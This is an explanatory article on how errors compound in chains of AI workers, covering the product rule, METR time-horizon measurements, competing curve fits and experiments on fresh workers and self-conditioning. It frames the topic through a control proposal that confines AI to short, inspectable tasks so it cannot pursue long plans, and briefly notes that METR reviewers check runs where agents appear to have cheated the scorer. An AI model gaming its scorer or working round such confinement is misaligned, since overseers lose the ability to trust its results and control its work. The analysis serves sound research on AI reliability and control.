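# Error accumulation in chains of AI workers and the effect of verification checkpoints

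## Why small error rates compound in chained work

Error accumulation is the loss of reliability that comes from doing a long task in dependent steps. If any step can go wrong, and a mistake in one spoils those that follow, the whole task succeeds less often than a single step does, and each added step widens the gap. The same arithmetic applies to production lines and computer circuits. It now matters in practice for AI because developers build systems in which many models, or many short runs of the same model, share one long job.

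Suppose a company is building a feature that lets customers export their invoices as a spreadsheet, and splits the work among twenty AI *workers*. A worker is one call to an AI model, or one short run of an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a code editor), which does one piece of the task, passes on its result and ends. The first worker writes down the requirements, the second chooses the data format, the third writes the database query, and so on until the twentieth updates the manual. Each piece is a *step*, which can be right or wrong. The twenty steps form a *chain* because each step after the first uses the result of the one before.

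The *step error rate*, ε, is the probability that a worker gets its step wrong when its input is right, and the step success rate is p = 1 − ε. An error is *absorbing* if no later step repairs it and it alone spoils the whole chain. For example, the second worker might pick a format that drops the cents from every price. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a test suite, another model or a person reading the code. A *checkpoint* is a point in the chain where a verifier examines the work and the system saves the accepted state. A bare chain has no verifiers or checkpoints, and its success rate is the baseline for judging any remedy.

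The reliability of chained work matters for AI safety because some proposals would confine AI systems to short tasks. A worker that runs for ten minutes, sees only its own piece of the job and keeps no memory afterwards has little room to pursue a long plan of its own, and people can inspect what it hands over. Long jobs then have to run as chains of these workers. If developers can make the chains reliable, confinement requires some extra computing and checking. Otherwise, anyone who adopts this design also gives up useful work that a single long-running agent would have done. Speed matters too, and a reliable chain of confined workers could still carry out a harmful task.

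### The product rule and its inverse

The first worker succeeds with probability p. In a share p of those cases the second succeeds as well, which makes p × p for the two together. Carrying on to step n gives

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ = (1 − ε)ⁿ

With twenty workers who each succeed 99% of the time, the invoice feature comes out right in 82% of attempts. At 95% per worker the figure is 36%. Longer chains fare much worse:

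| Step success rate p | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that (1 − ε)ⁿ never exceeds e^(−εn), because the logarithm of 1 − ε is never larger than −ε. For small ε, the two expressions are nearly equal. A chain of 1/ε steps, which contains one error on average, therefore has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of containing no errors, which is why that figure appears twice.

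Turning the rule around gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of the table uses this formula with s = 0.5. Requiring a higher success rate makes the allowable chain much shorter. At p = 0.99, a chain can run for 69 steps before its success rate drops to 50%, but for only about 10 before it drops to 90%. The ratio between those two lengths is the same for every p.

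When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −ε, so the length for even odds is roughly 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles this length from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an economic conclusion from this relationship. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small gain near the maximum score on a single-step test, but in a long task it doubles the amount of work the model can finish at the same odds.

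### What happens when the assumptions fail

The rule, as usually applied, assumes that the steps are independent, that they all have the same error rate, that the result needs every step, and that no mistake is repaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore treat pⁿ only as a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

The derivation above holds even if the steps are not independent, because it multiplies the chance that each step goes right given that every earlier step has gone right. Independence matters when somebody measures each step's success rate separately and multiplies the results. If successes tend to occur together, that product is too low, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In an extreme case, one request in a hundred is so garbled that all twenty workers fail on it, and every other request goes through without a fault. Each worker,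 tested alone, succeeds 99% of the time. The chain also succeeds 99% of the time, but the product rule would give 82%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks from the software company Postman, found that models completed chains more often than multiplying their success rates on single subtasks would predict. It tested 19 models on chains of up to twenty dependent subtasks in simulated web services, and on the same subtasks singly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on a chain of twenty, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Across all the models, on chains that at least some model could pass, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

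Part of the gap between the predicted and observed success rates comes from the grading. A chain passed if its final answer, its final state and the earlier results that later ones depended on were right, so an agent could pass without getting every subtask right. Successful runs on the twenty-subtask chains typically took only 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to correlated competence, meaning that a model that copes with the early part of a simulated service tends to cope with the later part. They do not measure the two effects separately. Their result is good evidence against multiplying success rates from isolated tests, but much weaker evidence against the product rule for a chain that needs all of its steps.

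Errors that come in runs also make the average error rate misleading. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that when an agent takes one step off the usual path to a solution, the chance that its next step is also off the path rises by 22.7 percentage points. Suppose outright errors followed the same pattern, with a 1% chance of an error after a correct step and about 24% after a wrong one. The average error rate over a long run would then be 1.3%, and putting that average into the formula would give a 27% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error. The true chance would be 37%, because the extra errors all fall in chains that have already failed.

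When the error rate varies between steps, the chain's success rate is the product of the separate success rates, which is never higher than the figure their average would give. If the error rate rises along the chain, success falls faster than the constant-rate table shows. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. A falling error rate can slow the decline in success or even stop it. If the first step fails 10% of the time, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, success levels off at about 81%, however long the chain becomes.

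Dropping the third assumption shortens the chain. If the invoice feature works whether or not the manual is up to date, the last step does not count, so the exponent is 19 instead of 20.

Repair has the largest effect on survival. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model, using invented parameters, in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of returning a contaminated run to the clean state, about six in ten survive. Working the same model forward shows that survival still decays exponentially with repair, halving about every 150 steps, because some contaminated runs fail before they are repaired.

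### LeCun's argument and the decisive-points reply

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument that the dominant kind of language model cannot work for long outputs. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the argument on a slide in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the independence of the errors "a very strong assumption". He still kept the conclusion and repeated it in September 2025,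 according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a flawless text halves about every 70 tokens, which is a few sentences. Miranda accepts the algebra but disputes the error model, especially the premise that a model can never recover from a wrong token. Errors compound at a different rate in a system that can test its output and go back.

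Long correct outputs alone do not settle the dispute, though. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of looking up numbers and adding them in a single turn. A model with a constant error rate of 0.03% per step would have even odds of doing this, so the result is compatible with exponential decay at a very low rate. Showing that LeCun's formula has the wrong form, and not just that its value of e is too large, requires a reason why errors would not grow in proportion to length.

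Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer one. They divide the tokens of a text into k key tokens, which carry facts, logical turns and references to distant passages, and the remaining n − k, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. With separate error rates for the two kinds,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non, the error rate on non-key tokens, to shrink towards zero as context builds up, so that reliability depends on k, the number of key tokens. If k grows like the square root of the text's length n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens, and a 1% error rate on those gives a 37% chance of success. The uniform formula, which applies the 1% error rate to every token, gives a chance of less than 1 in 10^40. If k grows only with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls as a power of n. If k reaches a maximum,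 the chance of success stops falling.

The argument depends on how fast k, the number of key tokens, grows, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the success rate still decays exponentially, only more slowly. At 9%, the 10,000-token text has 900 key tokens and a success rate of about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than the text, but they describe their framework as a synthesis of other people's results, not as curves fitted to data.

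There is firmer evidence that a few points decide the outcome. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) restarted small models' solutions to mathematics problems 64 times from each token to find tokens after which the estimated chance of a correct answer dropped sharply. For failed solutions by Llama-3.1-8B on one set of school problems, restarting just before the first such token gave a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when restarting just after it. Still, 32.4% of the solutions that contained such a token ended correctly.

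In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) let a stronger model replace about 4% of a very small model's tokens, at the places where the two disagreed most. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 13% to 29%. Replacing 25% of the tokens at random gave slightly lower accuracy. Words that set the plan made up 1.9% of the small model's text but a third of the replacements. Both experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and neither measured how the number of decisive points grows with length.

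The reply also applies to chains of workers, but concentrating the errors in a few steps does not in itself make a chain safer, contrary to how people often put it. Suppose that five of the twenty steps in the invoice feature are hard choices, such as the data format, with an error rate of 5% each, and the other fifteen are routine, at 0.1% each. The chain succeeds 76% of the time. With the same average error rate spread evenly over all twenty steps, it succeeds 77% of the time.

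The difference appears when the task gets longer. If the company adds twenty more routine steps, the success rate falls only to 75%. If the new steps include five more hard choices, it falls to 58%, about what the uniform rule predicts.

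## How agents' success rates fall with task length

The product rule turns a step error rate into a success rate for a whole chain, but for most jobs that AI agents do, nobody knows how many steps there are or how often each one fails. It is easier to measure how often an agent completes whole tasks that take people a minute, an hour or a day, and researchers have done this. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, and analysts disagree about which curve describes them.

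### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR considered it a sensible measure because agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single action.

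METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite has 228 tasks in 79 families (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest less than 30 hours.

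An agent then makes several independent attempts at each task, currently six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers check the runs that look as if the agent cheated the scorer. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is the S-shaped logistic curve, so its name is the log-logistic. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

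t(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the bracketed term equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and shorter when β is smaller.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

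### The latest horizons and their limits

In METR's first results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 50% horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A year after those first results, on a larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to Barry's research note for METR (2026). A table in the note implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon had grown twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold.

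The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to test Opus 4.6. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate drops. The human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged when announcing the current suite that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

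In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

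*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest capability update, adds tasks far longer than the old ones and some that have no automatic scorer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The time horizons in this section all come from the older, automatically scored tasks, so they probably overstate how well agents do work that takes judgment.

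### A half-life for AI agents

A horizon is one point on a curve. To predict what happens at twice the length, or at 99% reliability, one needs the rest of it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest candidate. In the March 2025 data, observed Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, agents fail about as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. That chance is a *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next unit of a task given no failure so far. If it is constant, success falls exponentially:

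P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps. The 50% horizon h works like a half-life, measured in the minutes a person would need for the task. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The same formula fixes every other horizon. For a success rate p,

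t(p) = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon at 0.15 and the 99% horizon at 0.0145, or about one-seventieth. In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. If the 50% horizon doubles every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

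Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He favored the exponential largely because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. He also proposed the product rule as the mechanism, which would suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

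Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard pattern predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting twelve hours, where a constant hazard would give 6%. People may repair more of their errors. Another possible explanation, also from Ord, is that the human curve pools people of different ability, and an average of fast and slow exponential decays falls more slowly than any single exponential.

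### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull. It has one more parameter, the shape κ:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's half-life curve. The hazard rate rises with task length if κ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for humans. It clustered between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and was about 0.37 for humans. Stronger models had much lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

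In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and wrote that agents probably have no half-life after all. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well.

If κ = 0.7, then at twice the 50% horizon (t/h)^κ is 2^0.7, or 1.62, and the success rate is 2^(−1.62), or about 32%. A constant hazard would give 25%. On tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, the agent does worse than Ord first thought. At a tenth of that horizon it succeeds 87% of the time instead of 93%, and its 80% horizon is 0.20 of the 50% horizon instead of 0.32. The table compares the curves, with every horizon given as a fraction of the 50% horizon. The log-logistic row uses the β that gives the same 80% horizon as κ = 0.7.

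| Curve | Success at 2 × the 50% horizon | Success at 8 × | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard (κ = 1) | 25% | 0.4% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.0145 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 32% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.0024 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.86 | 36% | 14% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.0047 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (humans) | 41% | 22% | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |

In the human row, the curve gives a 22% success rate at twelve hours, which is eight times an hour and a half. This agrees with the observation that puzzled Ord. But the curve also puts the 99% horizon at 0.00001 times an hour and a half, or about a twentieth of a second, and people can obviously do longer tasks than that with 99% reliability. The curve is therefore useless for very short tasks, though it can still describe the middle of the data well.

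### How much the choice of curve matters

The two-parameter curves fit the data about equally well. Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic on 14 language models, and each fit better on seven. A joint analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Barry tested about a dozen curves by holding out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results. The best was a log-logistic with the same β for every model. The Weibull and METR's standard curve were among those that did nearly as well.

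The choice of fit affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. In a METR note, Barry reports that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Much of this difference arises because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, which agents occasionally fail. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% one.

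Barry showed the effect by changing Opus 4.6's record so that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR (2026) lists the same weakness among the method's limitations. The method has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

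The choice of fit also affects estimates of κ. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard fit puts the 80% horizon at 0.10 of the 50% horizon, well below even the 0.20 that κ = 0.7 implies. The fit with a shared β, which predicted hidden tasks best, gives a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The apparent lag in the 80% horizon since 2025 may therefore be due as much to the fitting as to the models.

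At a 99% success rate, the curves are little more than guesses. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while κ = 0.7 gives less than two minutes. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% would give about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result. Hamilton estimates that detecting failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

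Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic's and concludes that nobody knows which is right. The difference in shape explains only part of that gap. The two curves in the table that share an 80% horizon differ by a factor of two at 99%. For the two fits to be twenty times apart at 99%, they must already differ by about a factor of two at 80%, which is within the range Barry found among reasonable methods. More data on ordinary short tasks would therefore narrow the gap considerably, even without measuring 99% reliability directly.

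Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also change the high-reliability horizons. Moss (2026) gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its length. The resulting curve for a typical task differs from the average over all tasks, because the average includes some short tasks that the agent nearly always fails. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, more than any of Barry's changes. The average curve is the right one for predicting how an agent will do on a task picked at random, but the agent can be expected to do better than that on a short task known to be ordinary for its length.

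Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption of a fixed shape. They fitted a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI models, that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In METR's suite, a half-hour task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their two statistical models predicted results on held-out task families better than the shared-β curve on all twelve measures, though much of the gain was for older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

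That flat stretch is evidence against any simple law for the rate of failure per minute of human working time. If this rate, called the hazard, were constant or fell smoothly as in a Weibull curve, an agent would do noticeably worse on half-hour tasks than on two-minute ones.

### Human time as a stand-in for steps

METR measures horizons in hours of human work, but the product rule uses steps, and the data don't establish how many steps make up an hour. Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a constant hazard. If a step takes a person half an hour, the horizon contains 24 steps and the step error rate is 2.8%. If a step takes three minutes, there are 240 and the rate is 0.3%. Agents also divide the work differently from people. METR observes that they take fewer actions, often writing in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error.

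The human task times are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though this range is very uncertain. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the failed ones too, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose instead, by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

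The relation between task length and success also changes outside METR's task suite. METR expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its tasks are self-contained, and its human testers start with little context, like a new hire. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare a benchmark with estimates for messier work, but METR's chart is still not a reliable source for the error rate per step in a company's own chain.

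METR also doesn't count work that splits easily as a long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A chain of workers has to divide this kind of job, but the horizon data cover agents that did it in one run.

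Whether splitting the job lowers reliability depends on how the success rate falls with task length. Suppose each of the twenty pieces of the invoice feature would take a person half an hour, and the company's agent has a ten-hour horizon. With a constant hazard, a worker completes each piece 96.6% of the time and the chain of twenty succeeds 50% of the time, the same as one agent doing the whole ten-hour job. With κ = 0.7, a worker completes each piece 92% of the time, and if the pieces fail independently, the chain succeeds 18% of the time.

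Given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, splitting a job into very small pieces would lower its chance of success. If an agent gets both half-hour and two-minute tasks right 90% of the time, replacing one half-hour piece with fifteen two-minute pieces cuts the success rate from 90% to 21%. But the two-minute tasks in METR's suite are self-contained problems, and a two-minute slice of a larger job may well be easier.

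The 18% figure depends on why κ is below 1. It holds if an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a job, because each new worker then starts at the riskiest point. But κ would also be below 1 if every job had a constant hazard and some jobs were harder than others. The pieces of an easy job would then all be easy, failures would cluster in the hard jobs, and the chain would succeed 50% of the time, the same as the single agent. Zhao proves that horizon curves cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

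## Whether errors become more likely as a task goes on

Splitting a job among fresh workers lowers its chance of success if the hazard rate falls as a worker progresses. If the rate rises, splitting helps, because each new worker takes over before the rate has risen much.

Suppose one agent would complete the whole job with probability S. The company cuts the job into j equal pieces, gives each piece to a fresh worker and loses nothing in the handoffs. Under a Weibull curve, a piece 1/j as long succeeds with probability S^(j^(−κ)). Multiplying j of these together gives

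P(all j pieces right) = S^(j^(1−κ))

The table applies this to a job on which a single agent has even odds.

| Fresh workers | κ = 0.7 | κ = 1 | κ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 43% | 50% | 61% |
| 8 | 27% | 50% | 78% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 86% |
| 100 | 6% | 50% | 93% |

Real handoffs lose some information. Eight workers need seven handoffs, and at κ = 1.5 their advantage over the single agent disappears if each handoff spoils the job about 6% of the time. At κ = 1 they have no advantage even with perfect handoffs, so any loss makes the chain worse than the single agent.

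The formula uses the value of κ within a single task, but the Weibull fits to METR's data come from comparing different tasks of varying lengths. Those fits give a κ below 1, which would be evidence against using fresh workers if it also held within a task.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

If half of a company's jobs are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance, an agent fails on 10.5% of all jobs in the first hour. After ten hours, about nine in ten of the surviving runs are on easy jobs, so only 3% fail in the next hour. A plot of all the jobs together would show the hourly failure rate falling steeply, even though it never changes within a job.

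A single agent completes 51% of these jobs if they last ten hours. Ten fresh workers with an hour each would also complete 51%, because each job has its own failure rate, which stays the same throughout the job. Raising the first-hour success rate of 89.5% to the tenth power would wrongly predict 33%.

Zhao proves that every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, and every log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, is also the average of some set of constant-hazard curves. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, the usual fit gave a κ of 0.53. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can even hide a hazard that rises within each task. If the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, a fitted κ of 0.7 shows only that the κ within each task is at least 0.7.

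### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times helps to separate bad luck from difficulty. An agent that fails by bad luck will pass on some attempts, but it will fail every time if the task is too hard for it. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all pass or all fail, compared with about 60% if runs were independent, according to figures that Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian. Differences between tasks therefore explain many of the failures.

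Zhao uses this agreement to estimate κ. If a task's difficulty multiplies its hazard by the same factor in every run, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/κ) times as long. With a constant hazard, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task once. With κ = 2, it is only as hard as passing a task of about 1 hour 25 minutes once. κ can therefore be estimated from the horizontal gap between the curves for single runs and pairs.

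Zhao applied the method to two overlapping releases of METR's published runs and got the opposite of the earlier result. The analysis looked separately at models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for κ lay entirely above 1 for all five of these models in the older release and for nine of ten in the newer one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. κ was not significantly below 1 for any model in any of the main analyses or their variants.

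If κ is 1.9, splitting a task among eight fresh workers would raise a 50% success rate to about 90%. But the estimate is fragile. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, the interval for κ lay above 1 for three of the five models in the older release and none of the ten in the newer one. Runs launched together might also share faults, which would make them agree more than independent runs would. When only runs from different batches were compared, the result held for all five models in the older release, but for only three of the five in the newer release that this check could cover.

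A larger difficulty is that the estimate describes what happens within a task only if the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of four-hour tasks. Perhaps 90% of the four-hour runs are still sound after an hour, and the other errors come later. Or perhaps only 75% are still sound by then, because the longer task is harder from the start. A record of final passes and failures is consistent with both possibilities. Zhao proves more generally that if success falls with length, one can nearly always draw a single survival curve through the results, as if every short task were the opening of a longer one. Only unusual patterns, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks, can refute the assumption.

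For the company, whether splitting up the job prevents the damage matters more than when the damage happens. If ten-hour tasks are hard because the agent has to keep track of so much at once, a half-hour piece may be easy. But if the half-hour pieces of METR's ten-hour tasks are simply harder than its half-hour tasks, they will stay hard after the split, and using fresh workers will help much less than the formula predicts.

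### The same steps inside a longer task

To test the assumption, Zhao built tasks in different lengths that start with the same steps. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. Every result is a single digit, and a program checks each one. The 24-step version of a task is the first half of the 48-step version.

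In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such tasks eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the task had only 24 steps, and in 72% (573 of 800) when it had 48. In two further experiments with new tasks, the drop was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made too few mistakes on short tasks, so it was given longer ones. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48.

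Longer input accounts for much of this. Zhao also gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the answers. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens. The total loss in that experiment was 9.5 points because an extra sentence in the prompt had a small effect in the opposite direction. Asking Qwen3-8B for more steps made no clear difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about 54% of the loss (interval 40% to 69%), and asking for more steps explained most of the rest.

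If the second worker in a chain receives the input for the entire job but does only its own half, it will probably still have much of the penalty, and on Qwen3-8B nearly all of it. To benefit from the split, the worker needs a short input as well as a short assignment.

Errors were also much more likely in the second half of the long task than in the first. In the pilot, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that were correct through all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points lower than a constant hazard would have given. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the failure rate fell back to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. Two fresh workers with the pilot's short-task reliability, each doing half the steps, would get all 48 right about three-quarters of the time, while the pilot's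 figures imply that a single run did so at most 22% of the time.

This is the clearest demonstration that fresh workers can help, but it comes from two small models doing list arithmetic, where a single digit gives the second worker all the information it needs. Few parts of a software project can be summarized so completely.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A longer input can make later steps harder for an agent, and so can its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues separated the two influences with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a hundred common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. A turn counted as right if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

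Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the context alone lowered their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this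 *self-conditioning*. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a history full of errors with another error.

Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Prompting Gemma3 models, which lacked this training, to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training directs a model toward solving the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each new turn independently.

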